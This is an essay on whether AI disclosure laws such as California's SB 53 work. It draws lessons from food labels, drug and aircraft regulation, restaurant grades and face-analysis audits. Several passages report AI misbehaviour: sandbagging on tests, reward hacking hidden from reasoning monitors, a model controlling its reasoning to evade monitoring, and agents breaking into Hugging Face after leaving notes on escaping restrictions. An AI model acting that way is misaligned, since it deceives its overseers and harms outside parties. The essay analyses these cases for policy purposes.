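| Google | Evaluate a model again when an update makes it materially more capable | In February 2026 an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, with no new published risk evaluation | It ran on the older model, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |
| xAI | Do not release a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing this limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
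| Anthropic | Pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 | It couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead |

The xAI case is the clearest because xAI had promised a numerical limit. Nobody disputed the score, so xAI had to argue that the limit didn't cover the model. Google's case depends on what counts as a new model and can't be settled without Google's internal records. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the update had already been running on the new model.

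Anthropic changed its promise openly, which is more honest than leaving it on paper and ignoring it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But his account describes a serious problem for any disclosure that depends on a company's own assessment. The company has an incentive to find that its model isn't dangerous, because finding that it is can stop a valuable product.

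Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the company's more detailed commitments remain in a voluntary policy. The company can therefore depart from the voluntary policy and still truthfully report that it complies with its legal framework. Many people would assume that the more detailed document was the binding one.

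### How accurate food labels are

Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues examine how well those labels work in the United States, relying mainly on a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later abandoned random checks. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

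These figures are old, and the 48% covers only two vitamins. An inaccurate label also doesn't prove that the maker lied, since vitamin levels can vary between batches. Even so, food labels are easier to check than AI developers' disclosures. Anyone can buy a box of cereal and send it to a laboratory, but outsiders can't buy a language model's training data, and questioning the model is a poor substitute for inspecting that data.

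Private lawsuits haven't made up for weak official enforcement. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a misleading label, though they can sometimes use state law. Competitors can sue, and the juice company POM Wonderful took Coca-Cola to court over a drink it said was misleadingly advertised as pomegranate juice. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevented disease. A rival has a strong motive to expose a false label only when it costs the rival sales, and the rival may be just as unreliable about its own products.

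Companies can also make a disclosure less useful by disclosing too much. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing sesame than for omitting it. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

Some AI disclosures are cautiously worded. To comply with AB 2013, California's training-data law, Google published one brief statement covering its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube. It says datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. This is almost certainly true, but too vague to be of much use.

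### When silence is cheaper

The lawsuits that Shen and colleagues warn about can make silence cheaper than disclosure. Suppose a developer trained its model on pirated books. The law requires it to disclose this, and the penalty for silence is $1 million. If there is a 10% chance that the state will enforce the law, the expected cost of silence is $100,000. If disclosure adds a 5% chance that the books' authors will win a $50 million judgment, the expected cost of disclosure is $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent and save an expected $2.4 million.

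These numbers are invented, but $50 million is a reasonable guess for a judgment, since Anthropic settled one copyright case over books for $1.5 billion. The $1 million penalty is high for a law on training data. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows a civil penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. With a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty for one violation would be at most $250.

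The largest developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all posted summaries of their training data. The same arithmetic suggests why these summaries might be vague. Suppose the pirate-book company could satisfy the law by writing that its data "includes publicly available text", and that this added only a 0.1% chance of the judgment.

| What the company does | Expected penalty | Expected cost of the added lawsuit risk | Total |
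|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Names the pirated collection | $0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Publishes a vague summary | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A vague summary is the easiest choice for a company, which can still say that it obeyed the law. An official who only counted how many companies had posted a summary would find high compliance, even if the summaries were vague.

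Better enforcement alone wouldn't change the result, because even if the state caught every silent company, a $1 million penalty would be less than the $2.5 million cost of disclosing. For silence to cost more than disclosure, the penalty would have to exceed $25 million if the chance of enforcement were 10%, or $5 million if it were 50%. A fine of $100,000 for each day of silence would reach $25 million in 250 days. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, so even a 10% chance of it would have an expected cost of €30 million.

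Courts could also punish concealment. Suppose the authors had a 5% chance of finding the books and winning if the company stayed silent, and a 10% chance if it disclosed them. If a court doubled the judgment to $100 million because the company had hidden the evidence, silence would cost an expected $5.1 million and disclosure $5 million, so disclosure would now be slightly cheaper. The gap widens when employees can safely report false statements, because discovery becomes more likely.

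Customers can have the same effect. If a hospital refused to sign a contract worth $3 million in profit unless the developer named its data sources, the company would gain more by disclosing them than it risked in court. This may be one reason companies that sell to businesses score well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

A legislature could instead make it less legally risky for a developer to tell the truth, by letting it name its sources to a regulator that couldn't pass them on to people suing the developer. The developer would then have less reason to hide its use of pirated books, but the authors might never learn that it had used their work.

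None of these measures makes a vague summary unlawful. A legislature that wants developers to name the collection has to require it, preferably on a standard form that makes an empty answer obvious. The European Commission published a template for training-data summaries in July 2025, whereas AB 2013 lets each developer choose its own format.

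## Can lawyers, officials and the public understand what is disclosed?

A standard form makes an empty answer easy to spot, but even a full and truthful answer helps only readers who can understand it. David Heald, who studies public-sector accounting, distinguishes nominal transparency, in which information is available, from effective transparency, in which its audience can understand and use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) applies this distinction to software that governments use to make decisions about people. An organisation can open all its files and still achieve only nominal transparency if nobody outside it can understand them.

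Developers' reports on their newest models are hard for non-specialists to understand. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with separate parts on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Such reports rely heavily on test results, and a reader from outside the field can easily take a result to mean more, or less, than it does.

### What a test score leaves out

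A capability evaluation records what a model did with particular instructions, tools and effort, and the model might have done more with a better setup. OpenAI found that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other let it condense a long record of its work. A tester who left those settings alone would have published a lower score in good faith, and a criminal who spent a month looking might find even better settings.

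A model can also score misleadingly well because it saw the test questions during training, and Wan and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell. A model that recognised a weapons test and deliberately underperformed would look safer than it was, a possibility Google's report discusses in its own section. METR checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this behaviour by using AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it also revealed many instances of cheating.

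Some abilities go unreported because nobody has a test for them yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading that reasoning. The test that revealed this ability didn't exist when Google released the model, so even a thorough system card would have omitted it.

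### A measure that experts struggle with

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to describe AI capabilities in terms outsiders can understand. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that those of public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the figure in a year-old report would be about a tenth of the current one.

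A model with a horizon of 27 hours would fail about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace an engineer for three working days. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who cited the chart as proof that human-level AI was close, worriers who cited it as evidence of a coming apocalypse, and chief executives who changed their strategy because of it. The chart measures neither how many jobs AI could take over nor how likely a catastrophe is. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

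Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that once a model solves the hardest tasks in a test, the test can no longer set an upper limit on what the model can do. METR's tests had nearly reached that point by March. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

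Longer tasks would help, but skilled people have to attempt them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The timings are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10%.

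Most of these tests also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that takes judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general.

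AI agents' success rates vary widely by task, even within one company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

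A company could truthfully quote any of these figures. An overall average would depend on the mix of work. If nine in ten tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would succeed about 74% of the time, but only about 30% if the proportions were reversed. TechRadar also gave its article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) a second headline, about agents completing "nearly half" of their tasks.

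Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such internal figures show how far the famous charts overstate what AI does in practice. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He estimated the benchmark figures by converting them from a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, the charts would mislead a legislator who had seen nothing else.

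### No successes in ten attempts

Suppose a system card reports that testers asked a model ten times to break into a well-defended server, and that it failed every time. Ten failures are far from enough to show that the model can't do it, though a reader could easily conclude that it can't.

If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 26%, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. By the usual standard, ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

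A much lower rate could still be dangerous. A model that succeeded 1% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time, so this test would usually miss the problem. But if people made 10,000 attempts after release, about 100 would succeed. One attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts without a success.

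*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the vertical axis of progress charts, argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. For some tasks, any success at all is transformative and a higher success rate matters much less, so a rise from 0% to 2% may matter more than one from 60% to 80%.

The arithmetic also depends on the ten attempts resembling what people would try in real life. If the testers used one clumsy prompt, even 299 failures wouldn't show what a better prompt could do. A lawyer who can't follow the algebra can still ask the developer whether the attempts were realistic.

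| What a lawyer should ask | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did the testers make, and with how many different prompts? | A few similar failures rule out very little |
| What tools, time and computing power did the model have? | With more of them it might have succeeded |
| What counted as a success? | A model that completes nine steps out of ten could still be a great help to a criminal |
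| Could the model have seen the questions in training, or recognised the test? | It may have remembered the answers or held back |
| Which version did the company test, and when? | Customers may be using a different one |
| How did skilled people do on the same task? | A score of 40% may beat most experts |
| What result would have delayed the release? | If no result would have, the test had no bearing on the decision |

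METR did something similar with GPT-5. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Such answers are still only the company's word, but a written answer to a precise question is easier to prove false, and to punish if it is, than a vague paragraph in a system card.

### Explanations that mislead

Someone who can't interpret test results may prefer to ask why the system made a particular decision. Many such explanations come from a separate program that doesn't examine the system's internal workings. It makes small changes to an application, such as removing a qualification, measures how the score changes, and lists the details that seemed to matter most.

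A dishonest vendor can exploit this method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built software that judged real people's records purely by race. When LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation programs, tested it on artificial variations of those records, the software detected the variations and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations often pointed to harmless features.

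Honest explanations may not improve decisions either. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a study in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see all the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't make better use of its advice and were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

A language model's written reasoning calls for caution, though it might seem more reliable because the model produces it before the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google set a penalty for reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high mark without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

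According to the passages of Google's report that Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for those terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

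In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalising the reasoning taught the model to keep quiet about hacking. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

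A transcript of a model's reasoning is much better evidence if nothing in training rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. A court or regulator that receives a transcript should ask whether anything did. SB 53 doesn't expressly require developers to disclose this.

### Expertise in legislatures, agencies and courts

The Office of Technology Assessment explained technical subjects to members of the US Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. Since 2009, the California Council on Science and Technology has placed scientists in the state legislature for a year at a time. A year is enough to learn how a bill works, but SB 53's first annual incident report will arrive about two years after the bill's introduction,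 when the placement of any scientist who was there at the time will have ended.

Agencies can have just as much trouble understanding what is disclosed. According to Busuioc and colleagues, officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". New York City's consumer department had the simpler job of checking whether companies had published their hiring audits, but it still missed most of the potential breaches that the state comptroller's auditors found. California's Office of Emergency Services, however, has recruited one of the Carnegie report's authors.

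Experts can also struggle to interpret what they are shown. METR's assessors had employee-like access to Anthropic, yet they reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it meant. An official with the unredacted report would have faced the same difficulty.

Judges have an established way to handle science they haven't studied. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives the wrong answer, and whether other specialists accept it. These questions are easier to answer for a DNA test than for a capability evaluation, which may be a few months old and have no known error rate.

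Some judges have been suitably sceptical of evidence produced with AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, an expert witness used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations. He couldn't remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

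Experts on AI can use it carelessly. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration about deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, because it cited articles that GPT-4o had invented.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would apply the usual reliability test to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. The rule would help judges assess evidence produced by AI, but it would help less when they must decide whether a company tested its own model properly. In those cases they will usually hear from two experts, one working for each side. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert but rarely do.

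### Testing bodies, standard forms and interpreters

Officials don't have to rely on a company's tests if another part of government can run its own. Britain founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, hired technical researchers, and persuaded leading developers to let the institute test some models before release. The institute also relates its results to human experience, so a minister can understand them without knowing what tasks the models were given. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that one model had completed tasks that usually need more than ten years' experience.

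Britain's AI testing institute began with no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on the companies' goodwill. That gives a testing body some reason to be tactful in public. It also has to compete with the companies for staff. Even so, it can give officials a second opinion from people who don't work for the developer, and a government without such a body could at least read what the British one publishes.

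Standard forms would help most with comparison. In autumn 2026, evidence appeared on how much AI was speeding up research at three companies. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration", while OpenAI published success rates for different kinds of task. OpenAI had also disclosed that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this ratio measures how long the agents ran and doesn't mean that research went three times faster. Legislators can't tell from these figures how much the companies differ.

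A form could require the same few facts about every test: the date, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and successes, and the highest success rate that the result doesn't rule out. An entry reading "0 of 10; up to 26% possible" would prevent the worst misreading of the server example, and the developer would already have the numbers. The law needn't specify the tests, because an agency could revise the list of tests every year without changing the form.

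The rule would also have to specify which models need a form. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", although the company promoted it as more capable than GPT-4o.

Outsiders can produce comparable figures without waiting for a law. The security company Gray Swan runs the same 25 scenarios on different developers' agents and records how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reported rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Cawley (2026) presented the findings to a wider audience on the news site TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Outsiders can only test models that anyone can buy, so this method misses those that a company uses only internally.

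Journalists, academics and campaign groups can also act as what Busuioc and colleagues call "fire alarms", alerting parliaments on behalf of people who couldn't have spotted a problem themselves. Some explain the evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, does this for policymakers. Others mix explanation with argument. Four days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave its central estimate and uncertainty range, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He added that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong, but a hurried reader might attribute his forecast to METR.

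Intermediaries also choose what to read. Many will study a report on Anthropic's research, but far fewer will read the bias audit of a regional employer's hiring software, even though a rejected applicant might need their help more.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Officials may not need to understand how an AI model works in order to regulate it. Governments regulate medicines and aircraft, though few legislators understand pharmacology or aerodynamics. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without anyone fully knowing how it works, and regulators could approve it because trials showed what it did to patients. An official could also ask how often a model does something dangerous without being able to interpret the billions of numbers inside it.

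The people who review new drugs know the science. The FDA employs thousands of scientists, and its statisticians often reanalyse the data from a trial instead of relying on the manufacturer's summary. Since 1962 American law has required manufacturers to prove that a drug works through well-controlled studies, so reviewers know what sort of evidence to expect. AI has no agreed standard of evidence like this. A drug is also the same in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas an AI model may be changed after testing or may behave differently when it detects a test.

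Drug regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials miss rare side effects, just as ten attempts at a task with a 1% success rate will usually all fail. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. Incident reports could help detect rare problems with AI systems after release, if the law covered the right incidents.

A regulator can be told about a system without understanding it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently.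 Boeing had told the agency about the software, but in pieces, to separate groups of officials.

Legislators and judges therefore do not need to master the science if government specialists have mastered it and see all the evidence together. The FDA has such specialists, and they can insist on another trial before they approve a drug. California's Office of Emergency Services would have to hire more specialists, and SB 53 would give them no express power to ask a developer to rerun a test.

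## Does anything follow from disclosure?

Officials can read and understand a disclosure and still do nothing about it. For their book *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies, on subjects from company accounts to nutrition labels, to find out which had changed anything. They concluded that disclosure works when the people who receive the information use it in their choices, and the companies that disclose it notice those choices and respond as the policy intended.

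A policy can fail at either point. One failure in the book is the system of colour-coded terrorism alerts that the American government introduced in 2002, which warned people of increased danger without suggesting any specific action. Shen and colleagues conclude from the same book that public disclosures are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, partly because companies find loopholes.

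### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card to display in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but diners had no easy way to see the results.

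In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change. Cities within the county adopted the cards at different times, and only some made them compulsory, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants with and without them. Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Revenue also began to depend on hygiene, rising by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C, which gave restaurants a reason to improve. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and attributed a 20% fall to the cards.

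Sixteen years later, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and new data on infections that doctors must report. They found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards, so illness there was likely to fall anyway as the outbreak ended. They found the same apparent benefit when they applied the same test to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading.

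The revenue finding is separate, and it is still reasonable to think that diners used the cards. But the higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they seem, because an inspector who knows that an 89 will drive away customers may be tempted to add a point even if the kitchen is no cleaner.

The correction was possible because Los Angeles had years of hospital records and neighbouring counties to compare it with. A law meant to prevent AI catastrophes has no similar records or comparison group. If no catastrophe happens in the five years after SB 53 took effect, supporters and critics could disagree about whether the law or luck was responsible, and neither side could prove its case.

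### Conflicts of interest and sesame

Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while other students, acting as advisers, examined it closely and suggested a figure. Guessers and some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more the higher the guess, and half of these conflicts of interest were disclosed to the guesser.

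| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase in the advisers' figures. Their guesses averaged $3.35 below the advice they received without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure. The discount grew by $2.67, while the advisers had raised their figures by $4. Guessers who were told about the conflict ended up earning less than those who didn't know about it.

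Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice have a reason to exaggerate more, and they may also feel entitled to do so because the listeners have been warned. An AI developer that publishes a frank list of a model's weaknesses might feel similarly free to release it, although a company risks its reputation, whereas the students guessing the value of coins had little at stake.

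The advisers in that experiment couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one, and they were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. This effect is probably the better argument for disclosing conflicts. An evaluator that must publish its financial ties to a developer may decide not to take the money, which helps readers even if they never see the disclosure.

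A company can comply with a disclosure rule in a way that harms the people the rule is meant to protect. For example, a 2021 American law required companies to label foods containing sesame from January 2023. More than a million Americans are allergic to sesame. Bakeries that used it in some products now had to keep traces of it out of the others, which meant careful cleaning or separate equipment. Some found it cheaper to add a little sesame to everything and declare it. The Associated Press reported in December 2022 that the restaurant chain Olive Garden was adding "a minimal amount of sesame flour" to its breadsticks.

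The labels on such products are accurate. People with the allergy can read them, and they do change what they buy. But there are too few of these customers to make up for the cost of cleaning a bakery.

### The audit of face-analysis software

The best-documented case of AI companies improving after public exposure began with tests by outsiders. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. The software made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women.

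About a year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three products again, along with two that the first audit had not covered. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

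The two new companies, Amazon and Kairos, make the result much more persuasive. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, they should have done about as well as the other three, but their error rates resembled those of the other three before the first audit. However, two companies are a small comparison group, and the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have concentrated on faces like those in the test.

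The researchers needed only to be able to use the companies' products. They could measure the fault, name the company responsible, and let journalists and rivals repeat the finding. The companies could also fix the fault by retraining their software at modest cost, and sell a better product. In June 2020, IBM left the general market for facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software. By then, protests over the killing of George Floyd were putting much more pressure on both companies than any audit had.

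### What developers did when the Transparency Index asked

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) tested whether companies would reveal more if researchers asked them to. They cite the face-analysis audit as an inspiration. They warn that it is notoriously hard to establish why a company changes its behaviour, since companies rarely explain and usually have several reasons. In this case the request fairly clearly explains part of the change, because developers supplied previously unpublished information in reports they prepared for the Index.

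All eight developers that Bommasani and colleagues had scored before raised their scores, by 19 points on average, but AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Developers as a group still disclosed little about the copyright status of their data, the people who label it, and the effects of their models on society. They seem to have released mainly what was easy to release. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone used the new information to choose a different model, or whether any developer changed how it built its models.

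The improvement didn't last, and most companies declined to prepare a report for the 2025 edition. Fung, Graham and Weil help to explain this kind of decay. Disclosure burdens a few companies that can organise against it, while its many readers each benefit only a little and may not notice when it disappears.

### What followed the Hugging Face disclosure

Officials reacted much more strongly after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

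| What followed | Date in 2026 | What disclosure contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | It identified OpenAI and supplied some of the letter's wording |
| Alabama's subpoena | 24 August | OpenAI's post helped to define the events under investigation |
| New monitoring and emergency rules at OpenAI | Announced 26 August | Probably little, because the company had to fix the faults anyway |
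| California's subpoena | Late September | It added to what the state already knew from the incident |
| Delaware's subpoena | Reported 2 November | Unclear |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | OpenAI's earlier assurances about safety became part of the case against it |

Much of this would probably have happened without OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in, told the FBI and gone public. Criminal investigators might have traced the agents to OpenAI, but that could have taken months. OpenAI's post gave officials the company's name and an outline of the events within days.

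The attorneys general drew on both company disclosures and press reporting in their letter to OpenAI, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in. Several of the categories quote OpenAI's own post, and the count of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers came from Hugging Face's technical report. But the most damaging details came from Reuters, which had spoken to people familiar with OpenAI's work. Those details included notes that an agent had left on how to escape the company's restrictions, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

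Alabama issued its subpoena three weeks later under its consumer protection law, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The subpoena defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly as the events described in OpenAI's blog post, so the company's voluntary disclosure became the starting point for a compulsory one (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's department of justice served its own subpoena a year after it had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

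Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems, so they offer a rough comparison. Federal regulators were reportedly looking at several developers by the end of September, but California sued only OpenAI. If disclosure had been the main cause of the lawsuit, the other two companies would likely have been sued as well. The seriousness of what OpenAI's agents did better explains the lawsuit.

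### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

OpenAI says it took new precautions because of the incident and because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It has paused some training and now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It had such monitors before the incident but wasn't running them on the tests involved. The company calculated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

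OpenAI also changed who must act on a warning. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had good reason to make these changes even if nobody outside had known about the incident, because its own agents had taken control of one of its research clusters. But publishing the rules made it possible for outsiders to check whether staff follow them. An examiner could compare the time of each alert with the time somebody paused the activity, which is far easier than judging whether the company takes safety seriously.

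The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control. The complaint's first page invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but doesn't mention SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier developers. Broad, old laws may therefore do more than SB 53 to punish OpenAI for this incident.

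The state also criticises how long OpenAI took to notice the break-in. According to the complaint, the company claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state treats this as evidence of serious gaps in monitoring. In its August post, however, OpenAI says an alert from its own monitoring revealed the break-in. The company's records should show which version is right.

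According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number came out of an official inquiry, after the company had published several accounts of its own over two months. The state says that OpenAI still wouldn't give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the company was using its voluntary disclosures in place of the records officials had asked for.

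The court hasn't ruled on these allegations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The reply has some force, because a developer that sees a rival's admissions used in a lawsuit may decide to admit less. The state could reduce this risk by seeking lower penalties when a company reports promptly and fully, and higher ones when it conceals something.

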